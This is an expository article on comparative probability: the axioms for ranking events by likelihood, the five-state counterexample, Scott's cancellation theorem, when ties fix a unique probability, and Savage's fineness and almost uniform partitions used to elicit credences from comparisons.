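# When comparative likelihood judgements determine a unique probability, and how credences are elicited from preferences

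## Comparing events by likelihood: the basic terms

Comparative probability, also called qualitative probability, is the study of judgements that one event is at least as likely as another. A forecaster may be sure that rain tomorrow is more likely than snow, and snow more likely than a thunderstorm, without having a percentage in mind for any of them. Comparative probability theory starts from such rankings, whereas ordinary probability theory starts from numbers. The aim is to find the conditions under which a ranking determines a unique assignment of probabilities to the events.

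One reason to start from rankings is practical. Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, cite the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who held that people can realistically make comparative judgements directly, but not numerical ones. They add that comparisons appear to be more stable over time than point estimates. An older, more philosophical reason comes from Koopman, who took probability to be a relation between the knower and the known in *The Bases of Probability*. In a passage that Ibeling and colleagues quote, he called comparisons such as "more likely than" an expression of "the primordial intuition of probability". He regarded numbers as a construction from that intuition that works only under very special conditions.

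### Events, probabilities and atoms

An agent is unsure how many millimetres of rain will fall at a weather station tomorrow. A state fully specifies whatever the agent is unsure about, so here it is a single number, zero or greater. An event is a set of states. "No rain" is the set containing only 0, and "more than 5 mm" is the set of all numbers above 5. The set of all states, S, is the certain event, and the empty set, ∅, is the impossible event. Two events are disjoint if they have no state in common.

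The agent need not have a view about every set of states, so the theory starts with a fixed collection of events to rank. The collection is an event algebra if it contains not-A whenever it contains A, and A-or-B whenever it contains A and B. For rainfall, the unions of finitely many intervals form an event algebra, counting a single point as an interval. The event that rainfall is a whole number of millimetres is not in this algebra, because it consists of infinitely many separate points. A sigma-algebra is an event algebra that also contains the union of every infinite sequence of its events, so a sigma-algebra that contains the intervals also contains this event. If there are finitely many states, every event algebra is a sigma-algebra.

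A probability measure P gives each event a number between 0 and 1, gives S the number 1, and is additive, meaning that the number for a union of disjoint events is the sum of their numbers. P is finitely additive if this holds for any finite list of disjoint events, and countably additive if it also holds for infinite sequences of them. Someone convinced that the rainfall will exceed any figure one cares to name has a probability that is finitely but not countably additive. This person gives probability 1 to every event in the interval algebra that includes all amounts above some threshold, and 0 to every other event. The slices from 0 up to 1 mm, 1 up to 2 mm, and so on each have probability 0, but together they make up S, which has probability 1. Much of the theory of comparative likelihood does not require countable additivity, and "probability" with no qualification means a finitely additive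 one.

The comparative likelihood relation ≿ ranks events by how likely the agent judges them to be. A ≿ B means that the agent judges A at least as likely as B, A ≻ B means that the agent judges A strictly more likely, and A ∼ B means that the agent judges them equally likely. A null event is one that the agent ranks equal to the impossible event, as most forecasters would rank "exactly 3.2 mm". An atom is a non-null event whose every sub-event is either null or as likely as the whole. "No rain" is an atom for any forecaster who doesn't rank it as null, because it contains only one state. "Between 3 and 4 mm" is normally not an atom, because the forecaster can split it into two non-null parts, each less likely than the whole. An atom can also contain several states. For example, if "no rain" is an atom and "exactly 3.2 mm" is null, then "no rain or exactly 3.2 mm" is an atom.

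### The four axioms

A ranking has to be fairly orderly before any probability can match it. Mackenzie (2019), in *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms*, sets out the standard requirements and credits them to Sergei Bernstein (1917), Bruno de Finetti (1937), Koopman (1940) and Leonard Savage (1954). In a slightly economical form they are:

1. Order. For any two events, the agent judges at least one to be at least as likely as the other (the relation is complete), and if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C (it is transitive).
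2. Additivity. If C is disjoint from both A and B, then A ≿ B exactly when A-or-C ≿ B-or-C.
3. Non-negativity. Every event is at least as likely as the impossible event.
4. Non-triviality. Some event is strictly more likely than some other.

Any ranking that comes from a probability satisfies all four axioms. Additivity, for instance, holds because P(C) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels.

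Mackenzie states the third axiom in a stronger form, monotonicity: an event is at least as likely as any event it contains. A referee pointed out to him that the weaker form is enough. If A contains B, the part of A outside B is at least as likely as ∅, so adding B to both sides gives A ≿ B by additivity. De Finetti's own version makes an uncertain event always *more* probable than an impossible one, in the passage from his 1937 Paris lectures that Suppes reprints in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*. That rules out null events other than the impossible event itself, which is awkward for rainfall, though not for dice.

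People sometimes break these axioms. Mackenzie notes that experimenters have observed subjects failing to compare two options, and have distinguished this from judging them equal. He also cites Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 finding that people systematically violate additivity when they are told the odds of some events but not others. Some theories of uncertainty deliberately drop an axiom. As Ibeling and colleagues point out, imprecise probability gives up the requirement that any two events be comparable, and possibility theory gives up finite additivity. The four axioms are best read as describing an agent whose judgements are orderly, while leaving open whether numerical probabilities can represent them.

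### Adding one comparison to another

The additivity axiom allows the agent to add the same event to both sides of a comparison. Much of the theory depends on a stronger rule, which allows the agent to add two different comparisons together. If A and B are disjoint, A ≿ C, and B ≿ D, then A-or-B ≿ C-or-D. De Finetti remarked that something like this follows from his axioms when the events are all disjoint from each other.

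Additivity permits adding B to both sides of A ≿ C only if B is disjoint from C, which it may not be. The proof therefore first adds only the part of B that lies outside C, then adds the rest of B at the end.

1. If C and D overlap, replace D with the part of D outside C. By monotonicity this part is no more likely than D, so B is still at least as likely as it is, and the union C-or-D has not changed. So suppose from here on that C and D are disjoint.
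2. The part of B outside C is disjoint from both A and C. Add it to both sides of A ≿ C. The right-hand side becomes B-or-C, so A together with the part of B outside C is at least as likely as B-or-C.
3. The part of C outside B is disjoint from both B and D. Add it to both sides of B ≿ D. The left-hand side becomes B-or-C, so B-or-C is at least as likely as D together with the part of C outside B.
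4. By transitivity, A with the part of B outside C is at least as likely as D with the part of C outside B.
5. The overlap of B and C is disjoint from both of these events. Add it to each, and what remains is A-or-B ≿ C-or-D.

If either starting comparison is strict, so is the conclusion. The conclusion can fail if A and B are not disjoint. For example, suppose A and B are both "heads" on a fair coin, C is "heads" and D is "tails". Each starting comparison holds as a tie, but "A or B" is just "heads", which is less likely than "heads or tails".

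De Finetti saw how such comparisons could yield numerical probabilities. Suppose the agent can divide S into n cases and judges them equally likely. Combining these ties makes any r of the cases together as likely as any other r, and strictly less likely than any r + 1. A probability that respects these judgements must give each case 1/n and any union of r cases r/n, the familiar ratio of favourable cases to possible ones. De Finetti did not think this made probability objective, since all the subjectivity was already in the judgement that the cases were equally likely.

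De Finetti placed an event that is not a union of equal cases on the scale by comparing it with events whose probabilities are already known. Suppes observes that de Finetti never formally supplied the equal cases this requires. Suppes did so himself in 1974, by adding to the ranking a finite family of standard events built from n equally likely pieces. Each remaining event then either ties with a standard event or falls between two neighbouring ones, so it has a lower and an upper probability at most 1/n apart. A lottery with 100 equally likely tickets would locate the chance of rain to within one percentage point, provided the agent is willing to compare the weather with lottery tickets.

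### Whether a probability fits, and how many do

Without the equal cases, de Finetti's axioms do not suffice "to construct rigorously the whole theory of probability", although he wrote that the axioms would. The reason is clearer if one separates three questions: whether any probability fits the ranking, whether only one does, and how exact the fit is.

An agreeing measure is a probability P with P(A) at least P(B) exactly when A ≿ B, so it reproduces every judgement, including ties and strict comparisons. The four axioms do not guarantee that one exists. In 1959, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg gave a ranking over five states that satisfies all the axioms but that no probability reproduces. Mackenzie attributes the failure to atoms, which are non-null events that contain no smaller non-null event. A finite space has atoms, so it may have too few events to put the comparisons on a common scale.

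A ranking that agrees with one probability measure may agree with many others. With two states, the ranking that puts S first, then s₁, then s₂, then ∅ agrees with every probability measure that gives s₁ more than 1/2 and less than 1. Adding states can help narrow the range, but ties help more. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* gives two examples in which a ranking with ties determines a unique probability measure without using any numbers. Both have four states, and in both the agent ranks s₂, s₃ and s₄ as equally likely. In the first, s₁ is as likely as the other three together, so s₁ must have probability 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. In the second, s₁ is as likely as any two of the others together, so it must have probability 2/5 and each of the others 1/5.

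An almost agreeing measure gives A at least as high a number as B whenever A ≿ B. It never reverses a judgement, but it may give equal numbers to events that the agent judges unequal. Some rankings have an almost agreeing measure but no agreeing one. For example, suppose a dart lands somewhere on one of two rulers, one red and one blue, and an agent compares events by how much of the red ruler they cover, looking at the blue ruler only to break ties. This ranking satisfies all four axioms. For any n, the agent can cut each ruler into n equal lengths and pair each red length with a blue one to get n equally likely events. An almost agreeing measure must therefore give each pair probability 1/n. The blue ruler is less likely than any such pair, however large n is, so its probability must be 0. But the agent ranks the blue ruler strictly above the impossible event, so no probability agrees with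 the ranking. The only probability that almost agrees with it is the share of the red ruler that an event covers.

A similar gap separates the early work from Savage's. According to Mackenzie, Bernstein, de Finetti and Koopman all assumed that the agent can divide S into arbitrarily many equally likely events, which guarantees a unique almost agreeing measure but not an agreeing one. Savage wanted full agreement, so he imposed a stronger pair of conditions, fineness and tightness. Wakker (1981), in *Agreeing Probability Measures for Comparative Probability Structures*, later proved that this pair guarantees an agreeing measure on any event algebra, even one that is not a sigma-algebra. The two-stage approach works because every agreeing measure also almost agrees. If only one measure almost agrees, it is therefore the only candidate for agreement, and one need only check whether it ever assigns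 equal probability to events that the agent does not rank as equally likely.

This limits what an observer can learn about beliefs from choices. Savage proposed inferring A ≿ B from an agent's willingness to stake a prize on A rather than on B, but such bets yield only a ranking. If many probabilities agree with that ranking, reporting the agent's credence as 0.7 adds information that the choices don't provide. If none agrees, no single probability represents the agent's comparisons correctly. A probability that only almost agrees gives equal values to some events that the agent ranks differently and would bet on accordingly. The same limits apply to AI systems. A researcher who has a language model choose between bets collects a finite list of comparisons, and Ibeling and colleagues note that comparisons over a finite space vastly underdetermine the numerical probabilities.

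## Finite event spaces: when no probability fits, and when many do

If there are finitely many states, there are finitely many events, so an agent can rank them all with a finite list of comparisons. Usually many probabilities fit such a list, sometimes none do, and exactly one fits only in special cases.

### Many probabilities for one ranking

Suppose exactly one of three horses, a, b and c, will win a race. An agent judges a more likely to win than b, and b more likely than c, but thinks a will probably lose, so b-or-c ≻ a. The additivity axiom then settles every other comparison. From most to least likely, the ranking is S, a-or-b, a-or-c, b-or-c, a, b, c, ∅. Horse c ranks above ∅ because otherwise b-or-c would be only as likely as b, and so less likely than a.

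A probability p agrees with this ranking exactly when p(a) > p(b) > p(c) > 0 and p(a) < 1/2. The last condition comes from b-or-c ≻ a, since the two sides must add up to 1. If one draws all the ways of dividing probability among three horses as a triangle, the agreeing measures fill the inside of a smaller triangle, with these corners (listing a, b and c in order):

- (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)
- (1/2, 1/2, 0)
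- (1/2, 1/4, 1/4)

So p(a) can be anywhere between 1/3 and 1/2, p(b) between 1/4 and 1/2, and p(c) between 0 and 1/3, with the endpoints excluded. On each edge of the small triangle, one of the agent's strict comparisons becomes a tie, so the measures there only almost agree. The same holds with more states. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) notes that a strict ranking which agrees with one probability agrees with a whole class of them, and treats that class as a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two agreeing measures also agrees.

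Suppes (1986), in *Comment on Peter C. Fishburn, The Axioms of Subjective Probability*, stresses Fishburn's point that if the measure is not unique, neither conditional probability nor independence is well defined. In the race, if the agent learns that c has lost, the probability that a has won could be anything between 1/2 and 2/3.

We can know an agent's complete ranking of events and still not know whether the agent considers two of them independent. Suppose rain has probability 0.6, a late train has probability 0.7, and the two are independent. The four states then have probabilities 0.42 (both), 0.28 (late train only), 0.18 (rain only) and 0.12 (neither). Moving half a percentage point from "late train only" to "both" leaves the ranking of all 16 events unchanged, but rain and a late train are no longer independent.

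### A ranking that no probability fits

The five-state counterexample of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg rests on four comparisons, which van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, set out in a compact form. With the states numbered 1 to 5, they are:

- {4} ≺ {1,3}
- {2,3} ≺ {1,4}
- {1,5} ≺ {3,4}
- {1,3,4} ≺ {2,5}

If a probability p agreed with these judgements, the probabilities on the left-hand sides would add up to less than those on the right-hand sides. But states 1, 3 and 4 each appear twice on each side, and states 2 and 5 each appear once on each side, so both totals are 2p(1) + p(2) + 2p(3) + 2p(4) + p(5). Therefore no probability agrees with all of these judgements.

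The contradiction is easier to feel in terms of bets. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, pairs each comparison with a gamble that wins one unit if the likelier event alone occurs and loses one unit if the other event alone occurs. The agent should find all four of these gambles attractive:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
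| {1,3} against {4} | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| {1,4} against {2,3} | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| {3,4} against {1,5} | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| {2,5} against {1,3,4} | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Together they pay nothing in any state. An agent willing to pay even a small fee for each would be certain to lose money.

The standard axioms don't detect this because they compare events, and an event can't contain the same state twice. The argument above counts state 1 once for {1,3} and again for {1,4}, but the union of those events contains it only once. This is why the rule for adding comparisons requires the two likelier events to be disjoint. Among the four likelier events here, only {2,5} is disjoint from any of the others. Adding its comparison to the one for {1,4} gives {1,2,4,5} ≻ {1,2,3,4}, which reduces to the harmless conclusion that 5 is more likely than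 3.

The four comparisons must also belong to some complete ranking that satisfies the axioms. One such ranking orders events by total weight, where states 1 to 5 weigh 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10 respectively. Two disjoint events have the same total in only four cases: {4} and {1,3} both weigh 7, {2,3} and {1,4} both weigh 9, {1,5} and {3,4} both weigh 12, and {1,3,4} and {2,5} both weigh 14. The ranking breaks these ties as in the list above. If two overlapping events tie, it ranks them by what remains after removing the states they share. This last rule guarantees additivity. The ranking is also transitive, because no three events have the same total.

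There are 16 ways to break the four ties, and 14 of them agree with some probability, because a small adjustment to the weights produces each one. The other two are the ranking just described and the one Slinko prints, which breaks all four ties the opposite way. Conder and Slinko generalized this method. They start from a probability with a few well-chosen ties and break them in a pattern that no nearby probability can match.

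Since the weights never reverse a judgement, dividing them by 28 gives a probability that almost agrees with the ranking. With four or fewer states, every ranking that satisfies the axioms has an agreeing measure. According to *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011), every such ranking with five states has at least an almost agreeing measure. With six states, some rankings have neither. An agent with one of these rankings finds each gamble in some set attractive, although together the gambles lose in every state, even if no fee is charged. Slinko reports that a computer search found 5,202 such rankings of the events on six states.

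### Finite cancellation and Scott's theorem

The missing axiom must rule out such contradictions of any length. Take two lists of events, A₁, …, Aₘ and B₁, …, Bₘ, possibly with repeats. The lists are balanced if every state belongs to as many of the A's as of the B's. Finite cancellation is the condition that if two lists are balanced and Aᵢ ≿ Bᵢ for every i, then Aᵢ ∼ Bᵢ for every i. In other words, if the lists are balanced, an agent who judges some Aᵢ more likely than Bᵢ must also judge some Bⱼ more likely than Aⱼ.

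In 1964 Dana Scott recast the conditions of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg in terms of vectors and proved that a ranking of the events in a finite space has an agreeing measure if and only if it is complete, non-negative and non-trivial and satisfies finite cancellation. Cancellation implies transitivity and additivity, so they need not be separate axioms. For transitivity, suppose A ≿ B and B ≿ C, but C ≻ A. The lists (A, B, C) and (B, C, A) are balanced, so all three comparisons must be ties, which contradicts C ≻ A. For additivity, let C be disjoint from both A and B. The same argument works with the lists (A, B-or-C) and (B, A-or-C).

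Any ranking with an agreeing measure satisfies cancellation, because if the lists are balanced, the probabilities of the A's have the same sum as those of the B's. So if no A is less probable than its partner, none can be more probable either.

The converse is harder to prove. Mierzewski (2025) outlines Scott's proof in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* and uses a similar argument for a more general result. The proof goes as follows.

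1. Write each event as a row of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for each state it contains. Turn each comparison A ≿ B into the row for A minus the row for B. In the horse race, a ≻ b becomes (1, −1, 0), and b-or-c ≻ a becomes (−1, 1, 1).
2. An agreeing measure is a set of weights, one per state. Multiplying a difference row by the weights entry by entry and adding up must give a positive number if the comparison is strict, and zero if it is a tie. Geometrically, the weights define a flat surface through the origin, called a hyperplane. All the ties must lie on it and all the strict comparisons must lie on the same side of it.
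3. A standard theorem about separating hyperplanes leaves only two possibilities. Either such weights exist, or one can multiply some of the difference rows by positive numbers, including at least one row for a strict comparison, so that they add up to zero.
4. In the second case the multipliers can be whole numbers, because the rows contain only −1, 0 and 1. Multiplying a row by 3 amounts to listing the comparison three times. The result is a pair of balanced lists in which every A is at least as likely as its partner and at least one is strictly more likely. Cancellation forbids this, so the weights must exist.
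5. No weight is negative, because every state is at least as likely as ∅. The total is positive, because S ≻ ∅. Dividing each weight by the total gives a probability.

Cancellation is an infinite family of conditions because the lists can be arbitrarily long, but for any fixed number of states a finite number of checks is enough. With five states, it is enough to check lists built from at most four different comparisons, and with six states, at most five. Slinko reports that for n states this maximum lies between n − 1 and n + 1. Fishburn conjectured that it was always n − 1. Conder and Slinko disproved this with a ranking over seven states that passes every check with six or fewer different comparisons but fails one with seven.

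Ibeling and colleagues prove that no finite set of axioms about comparisons works for spaces of every size. They also show that a short, intuitive list of axioms is enough if the agent's statements can include sums, such as "the probability of A plus that of B is at least that of C". Checking statements for consistency stays in the same complexity class when sums are allowed.

This raises a doubt about how much Scott's theorem explains. The hope was to derive numbers from judgements that contain no numbers, but finite cancellation already looks a lot like addition. Mierzewski says that the combinatorial patterns in his own axioms, which adapt Scott's, can be seen as implicitly encoding probabilistic constraints. The gambles offer a partial defence, because a person need not accept probability theory to see what is wrong with favouring every gamble in a package that pays nothing overall. But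 this defence assumes that gambles which are attractive individually remain attractive together.

### Agents who leave some events uncompared

Scott's theorem requires the agent to compare every pair of events, a requirement Fishburn dropped in 1969. He considered an agent who makes some strict comparisons and leaves the other pairs open, and asked when some probability gives A a higher number than B whenever A ≻ B. Such a probability exists if and only if there is no finite list of the agent's comparisons in which every state appears on the less likely side at least as often as on the more likely side. In terms of gambles, every package of bets that the agent finds attractive must make a profit in at least one state. The four comparisons of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg violate this condition by themselves, so one can detect the problem without knowing how the agent ranks the other events.

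Fishburn's condition covers only strict comparisons, but people often say that A is at least as likely as B without saying whether it is strictly more likely. Mierzewski proves a version for an agent who makes both kinds of statement. If the agent makes at least one strict comparison, some probability respects all the statements exactly when no list of the kind Fishburn forbids contains a strict comparison. This result settled a question Konek raised in 2019 about when a probability can respect an incomplete ranking, although Mierzewski acknowledges that one could extract a similar condition from the 1959 paper with a little work.

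These theorems concern whether any probability fits. Leaving out comparisons can only enlarge the set of probabilities that fit. If the agent at the races declines to compare a with b-or-c, p(a) can be anything above 1/3, and the triangle of fitting probabilities becomes four times as large. The same happens when an observer has only a limited number of choices to infer from.

### Exactly one probability

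It takes ties to shrink the set of agreeing measures to a single point. Suppes gives the simplest case, de Finetti's n equally likely cases. Another is a three-state ranking with b ∼ c and a ∼ b-or-c. The second tie gives a probability 1/2, and the first divides the rest equally, so the only agreeing measure is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). This is a corner of the triangle from the horse race, where two of the agent's strict comparisons have become ties. One tie alone isn't enough. If a ∼ b but a ≻ c ≻ ∅, the agreeing measures form a line segment, with p(a) = p(b) anywhere between 1/3 and 1/2.

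A probability on n states has n − 1 numbers to determine, since the probabilities sum to 1. Each tie gives an equation, and a null state counts as a tie with ∅. If the ranking has an agreeing measure, that measure is unique exactly when n − 1 of these equations are independent, meaning that none follows from the others. With fewer independent equations, one can change the probabilities slightly without breaking any tie. A small enough change also preserves the strict comparisons, because there are finitely many of them and each holds by some margin, so it produces a second agreeing measure. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* (1988) similarly links uniqueness to linearly independent equations from ties in a related problem about measuring objects with several attributes.

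So a strict ranking, in which no two different events tie, never determines a unique probability if there is more than one state.

The ties need not be between single states. Suppose the agent judges that a ∼ b-or-d, b ∼ c-or-d, and a-or-d ∼ b-or-c, and that no state is null. These ties force the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, although no two states are equally likely. Fishburn and Odlyzko (1989), in *Unique subjective probability on finite sets*, studied which probabilities a ranking can single out in this way. There are few of them when n is small, but the number grows rapidly, and even for modest n they found "an amazing number and variety". One can list the smallest cases by hand. Leaving aside null states and the order in which one names the states, there is one such probability for two states and there are two for three states. For four states there are eight, with the probabilities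 in these ratios:

- 1:1:1:1, 2:1:1:1, 3:1:1:1 and 2:2:1:1
- 3:2:1:1, 4:2:1:1, 3:2:2:1 and 4:3:2:1

Several authors looked for axioms that guarantee a unique measure without the need to count equations. Duncan Luce gave a sufficient condition in 1967. *Axioms for Unique Subjective Probability on Finite Sets* (1989) extends it in three ways, and Van Lier (1989) found a simpler and more general sufficient condition. In *A Parsimonious Theory of Subjective Probability* (2021), Chew, Sagi and Wang instead obtain the ties from preferences. They call two events exchangeable if the agent doesn't mind swapping the prizes attached to them, and they characterise when these exchanges determine a unique probability on a finite space.

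In a finite space, uniqueness depends on the agent having enough exact ties. If the agent in the three-state example came to think b very slightly more likely than c, a range of probabilities would fit instead of just one. Suppes doubted that even a complete characterisation of the unique cases would be interesting, and he thought finite spaces were the wrong setting for the theory. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) mentions a way to keep finite rankings but move the theory to a different setting, by requiring that an agent could extend a finite ranking to a much richer, infinite collection of events. If the richer ranking had an agreeing measure, this requirement would exclude the ranking of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, because the measure would also have to agree with the original five-state ranking. The requirement would also let the agent compare a horse's victory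 with arbitrarily finely graded events, so the horses would not need to tie with each other.

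## Fineness: how comparisons fix a single number for each event

In a finite space, comparisons determine a unique probability only if the agent judges enough pairs of events exactly equally likely. In a richer space, the agent can compare any event with many small ones, which an observer can use like the marks on a ruler. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, turned this idea into a procedure that gives every event a number.

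### Measuring with equal pieces

Suppose each state specifies tomorrow's rainfall and where a spinner on a round dial stops. An observer wants a number for A, the event that more than 5 mm of rain falls. The agent won't name one but will compare A with events about the spinner. So the observer divides the dial into n equal sectors, which the agent judges equally likely, and finds the largest k for which the agent judges A at least as likely as the spinner stopping in one of k sectors. The choice of k sectors doesn't matter, as with de Finetti's equal cases.

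If a probability P almost agrees with the agent's ranking, it must give every sector 1/n. A is at least as likely as k sectors, so P(A) is at least k/n. A is less likely than k + 1 sectors, so P(A) is at most (k + 1)/n. (If k = n, then A is as likely as S and P(A) is 1.)

Suppose the agent would judge A exactly as likely as the spinner stopping within an arc of 132.4 degrees. The observer doesn't know this and asks only about sectors. With ten sectors of 36 degrees, A is at least as likely as three of them together (108 degrees) but not four (144 degrees), so P(A) lies between 0.3 and 0.4. With 100 sectors, P(A) lies between 0.36 and 0.37, and with 1,000, between 0.367 and 0.368. Each tenfold increase in the number of sectors gives one more decimal place. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* compares the method to finding a figure's area by counting squares on finer and finer grids.

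### Almost uniform partitions

Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, explains why Savage wanted to avoid the equal pieces that de Finetti and Koopman had assumed. An agent who is firmly convinced that a coin is fair has equal pieces, since she considers all sequences of, say, ten tosses equally likely. But Savage called such a coin "a considerable idealization", and he thought one could fairly object that postulating equal pieces was "flagrantly ad hoc".

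He found that a weaker condition is enough. An almost uniform partition divides S into n pieces so that no union of r pieces is more likely than any union of r + 1 pieces, for every r from 1 to n − 1. The pieces can therefore be somewhat unequal. A dial with five sectors of 32 degrees and five of 40 just meets the condition, because the five widest sectors cover 200 degrees and so do the six narrowest. With sectors of 31 and 41 degrees it would fail, because the five widest would cover 205 degrees and the six narrowest only 196. If only one sector differs from the rest, the difference can be larger, and that sector can be twice as wide as each of the others.

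To measure A with such a partition, the observer again finds the largest k for which some union of k pieces is no more likely than A. The bounds are now slightly wider. To derive them, let P be any probability that almost agrees with the ranking, and order the pieces from least to most probable under P.

1. The r least probable pieces have a total probability of at most r/n, because their average can't exceed the average over all the pieces, which is 1/n.
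2. The r most probable pieces have a total of at most (r + 1)/n. Their union is no more likely than that of the r + 1 least probable pieces, and step 1 limits the probability of the latter.
3. The r least probable pieces have a total of at least (r − 1)/n. The other n − r pieces are the most probable ones, so by step 2 they account for at most (n − r + 1)/n, which leaves at least (r − 1)/n.
4. A is at least as likely as some union of k pieces, so by step 3 P(A) is at least (k − 1)/n.
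5. Every union of k + 1 pieces is more likely than A, including the union of the k + 1 least probable ones. So by step 1 P(A) is at most (k + 1)/n.

Savage gives a looser upper bound of (k + 2)/n, although the sharper one follows from his first step. The difference doesn't affect his theorem, since either bound converges to a single number as n grows.

The table gives results for the same A with both kinds of partition. In the uneven partitions, half the sectors are narrow and half are wide, with the largest difference in width that the definition allows. The wide sectors are about 2% wider than the narrow ones at n = 100, and about 0.2% wider at n = 1,000.

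| Pieces | k, equal | Range for P(A) | k, uneven | Range for P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 100 | 36 | 0.36 to 0.37 | 37 | 0.36 to 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 367 | 0.367 to 0.368 | 368 | 0.367 to 0.369 |

The uneven partitions give a range twice as wide, which the observer can make up for by using more pieces.

Savage shows that if almost uniform partitions into n pieces exist for arbitrarily large n, they exist for every n, because one can group the pieces of a large partition to form a smaller one. For example, if the agent has an almost uniform partition into 107 pieces and the observer wants one into ten, the observer can make seven groups of 11 pieces and three groups of 10. Any r groups then contain fewer pieces than any r + 1 groups, so no r groups are more likely than any r + 1. This method always works for n groups if the large partition has at least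 n² pieces.

### Why only one probability can fit

The number k depends only on the agent's comparisons. If P and Q both almost agree with the ranking, then P(A) and Q(A) both lie between (k − 1)/n and (k + 1)/n, so they differ by at most 2/n. If almost uniform partitions exist for every n, this bound holds for every n, so P(A) = Q(A). The same argument applies to every event, so P and Q are the same measure.

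This proves that at most one probability almost agrees, but not that one exists. To prove existence, Savage defines P(A) as the limit of k/n as n grows. He shows that the limit exists by comparing the partitions into m and n pieces with a finer one into mn pieces. The difference between the fractions for m and n pieces shrinks to zero as m and n grow.

The limit must also be additive. If the pieces are equally likely and B and C are disjoint, the comparisons can be added. When B is at least as likely as 20 pieces but less likely than 21, and C is at least as likely as 30 but less likely than 31, B-or-C is at least as likely as 50 pieces but less likely than 52, so its count is 50 or 51. Savage shows that with almost uniform pieces, the count for the union differs from the sum of the two counts by at most two. This difference, divided by n, goes to zero as n grows.

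If A ≿ B, every union of pieces that is no more likely than B is also no more likely than A. The count for A is then never smaller than the count for B, so P(A) ≥ P(B). P is therefore an almost agreeing measure, but it may not be an agreeing one. If A is more likely than B by a margin smaller than any piece, the counts may be the same for every n, in which case P(A) = P(B).

Philosophers can read the procedure in two ways, which *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* calls constructivism and realism. For a constructivist who thinks credences consist only in preferences, an agent whose limit for rain is 0.3 thereby has a credence of 0.3. A realist thinks that the agent has beliefs independently of the procedure, which only measures them. For the constructivist, an agent without almost uniform partitions may have no precise credence, while for the realist the agent may have one that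 this procedure can't measure.

### What fineness requires

Almost uniform partitions are awkward to assume because the definition involves every union of pieces. Savage derives them from fineness, which concerns only single pieces. A relation is fine if, for every non-null event B, one can cut S into finitely many pieces, each no more likely than B.

Savage defends fineness, together with tightness, by imagining a coin tossed many times. However unlikely B is, there should be some number of tosses after which every particular sequence of heads and tails is less likely than B. These sequences are the pieces that fineness requires. The coin doesn't have to be fair. If B has a chance of one in a million, 20 tosses of a fair coin are enough, while a coin that lands heads 90% of the time needs 132, because its likeliest sequence, all heads, becomes improbable more slowly. *Better Foundations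 for Subjective Probability* finds the argument appealing but doubts that rationality requires anyone to divide events so finely. It treats fineness as a condition under which an observer can measure credences. This seems the better view, since an agent who has never thought about coins isn't irrational.

Fineness excludes some considered opinions. Koopman held that an event is always more probable than any smaller event it contains, even if the two have the same numerical probability. Savage illustrates the view with a marksman shooting at a wall. A given mathematical point on the bullet could hit a given mathematical line on the wall, so Koopman would rank this event above the impossible event, although its numerical probability is zero. In a fine relation, however, only null events have probability zero. If B is non-null, fineness guarantees that S can be divided into some finite number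 m of pieces, each no more likely than B. At least one piece has probability 1/m or more, so P(B) is at least 1/m.

Savage replied that he didn't think a person would distinctly prefer to stake a gain on the line rather than on the impossible event. A dot has a positive probability of hitting a narrow band, however small the dot and the band, and he thought that how to treat the ideal limit was a matter of taste. This defence is reasonable for a theory that infers beliefs from bets, since nobody can settle a bet on whether a mathematical point has hit a mathematical line. It has less force against someone who regards comparative probability as a relation between propositions, as Koopman did.

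### Fine relations with atoms

Niiniluoto (1972), in *A Note on Fine and Tight Qualitative Probabilities*, showed that, apart from null events, a fine relation is either atomless or consists of n equally likely atoms. This follows directly from the definition of fineness.

Let α be an atom and B any non-null event, and cut S into finitely many pieces, each no more likely than B. At least one piece contains a non-null part of α, since a finite union of null events is null. That part is as likely as α, because α is an atom. So α is no more likely than this piece, which is no more likely than B. Since B was arbitrary, no non-null event is less likely than α.

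We can now cut S into finitely many pieces, each no more likely than α. Each non-null piece must be an atom exactly as likely as α, because any non-null part of it is at least as likely as α. So S consists of equally likely atoms and perhaps some null pieces. This is again de Finetti's setting of n equally likely cases, so one measure agrees with the ranking and no other even almost agrees.

In his second edition, Savage requires each piece to be strictly less likely than B, because Malcolm Pike had pointed out that the first edition's definition was slightly too weak. The strict version excludes atoms. If B is an atom, each piece less likely than B can contain only a null part of B, and finitely many null parts can't make up B.

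### From fineness to almost uniform partitions

If a fine relation has no atoms, S has an almost uniform partition into n events for every n. Wakker's proof first constructs a sequence of small events to use as a standard of size, then divides S into n nearly balanced parts. It uses only finitely many cuts at a time, so it works on any event algebra. Savage's proof uses infinite unions to split events, so it needs a sigma-algebra.

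1. Cut the slices. S is not an atom, so one can divide it into two non-null parts. Set the likelier part aside as the first slice and divide the other part in the same way. Continue until there are n(n + 1) slices, counting the last remaining part as one. Each slice is non-null and no more likely than the one before it, since it lies inside the part that was the less likely half of the previous division. Call the last and least likely slice X.
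2. Deal out the heaps. By fineness, one can cut S into finitely many chips, none more likely than X. Deal the chips one at a time into n heaps, always adding the next chip to the heap that is currently least likely. At every stage any two heaps differ by no more than X, in the sense that removing a part no more likely than X from the likelier heap makes it no more likely than the other. A new chip can't break this, because without that chip its heap was the least likely of all.
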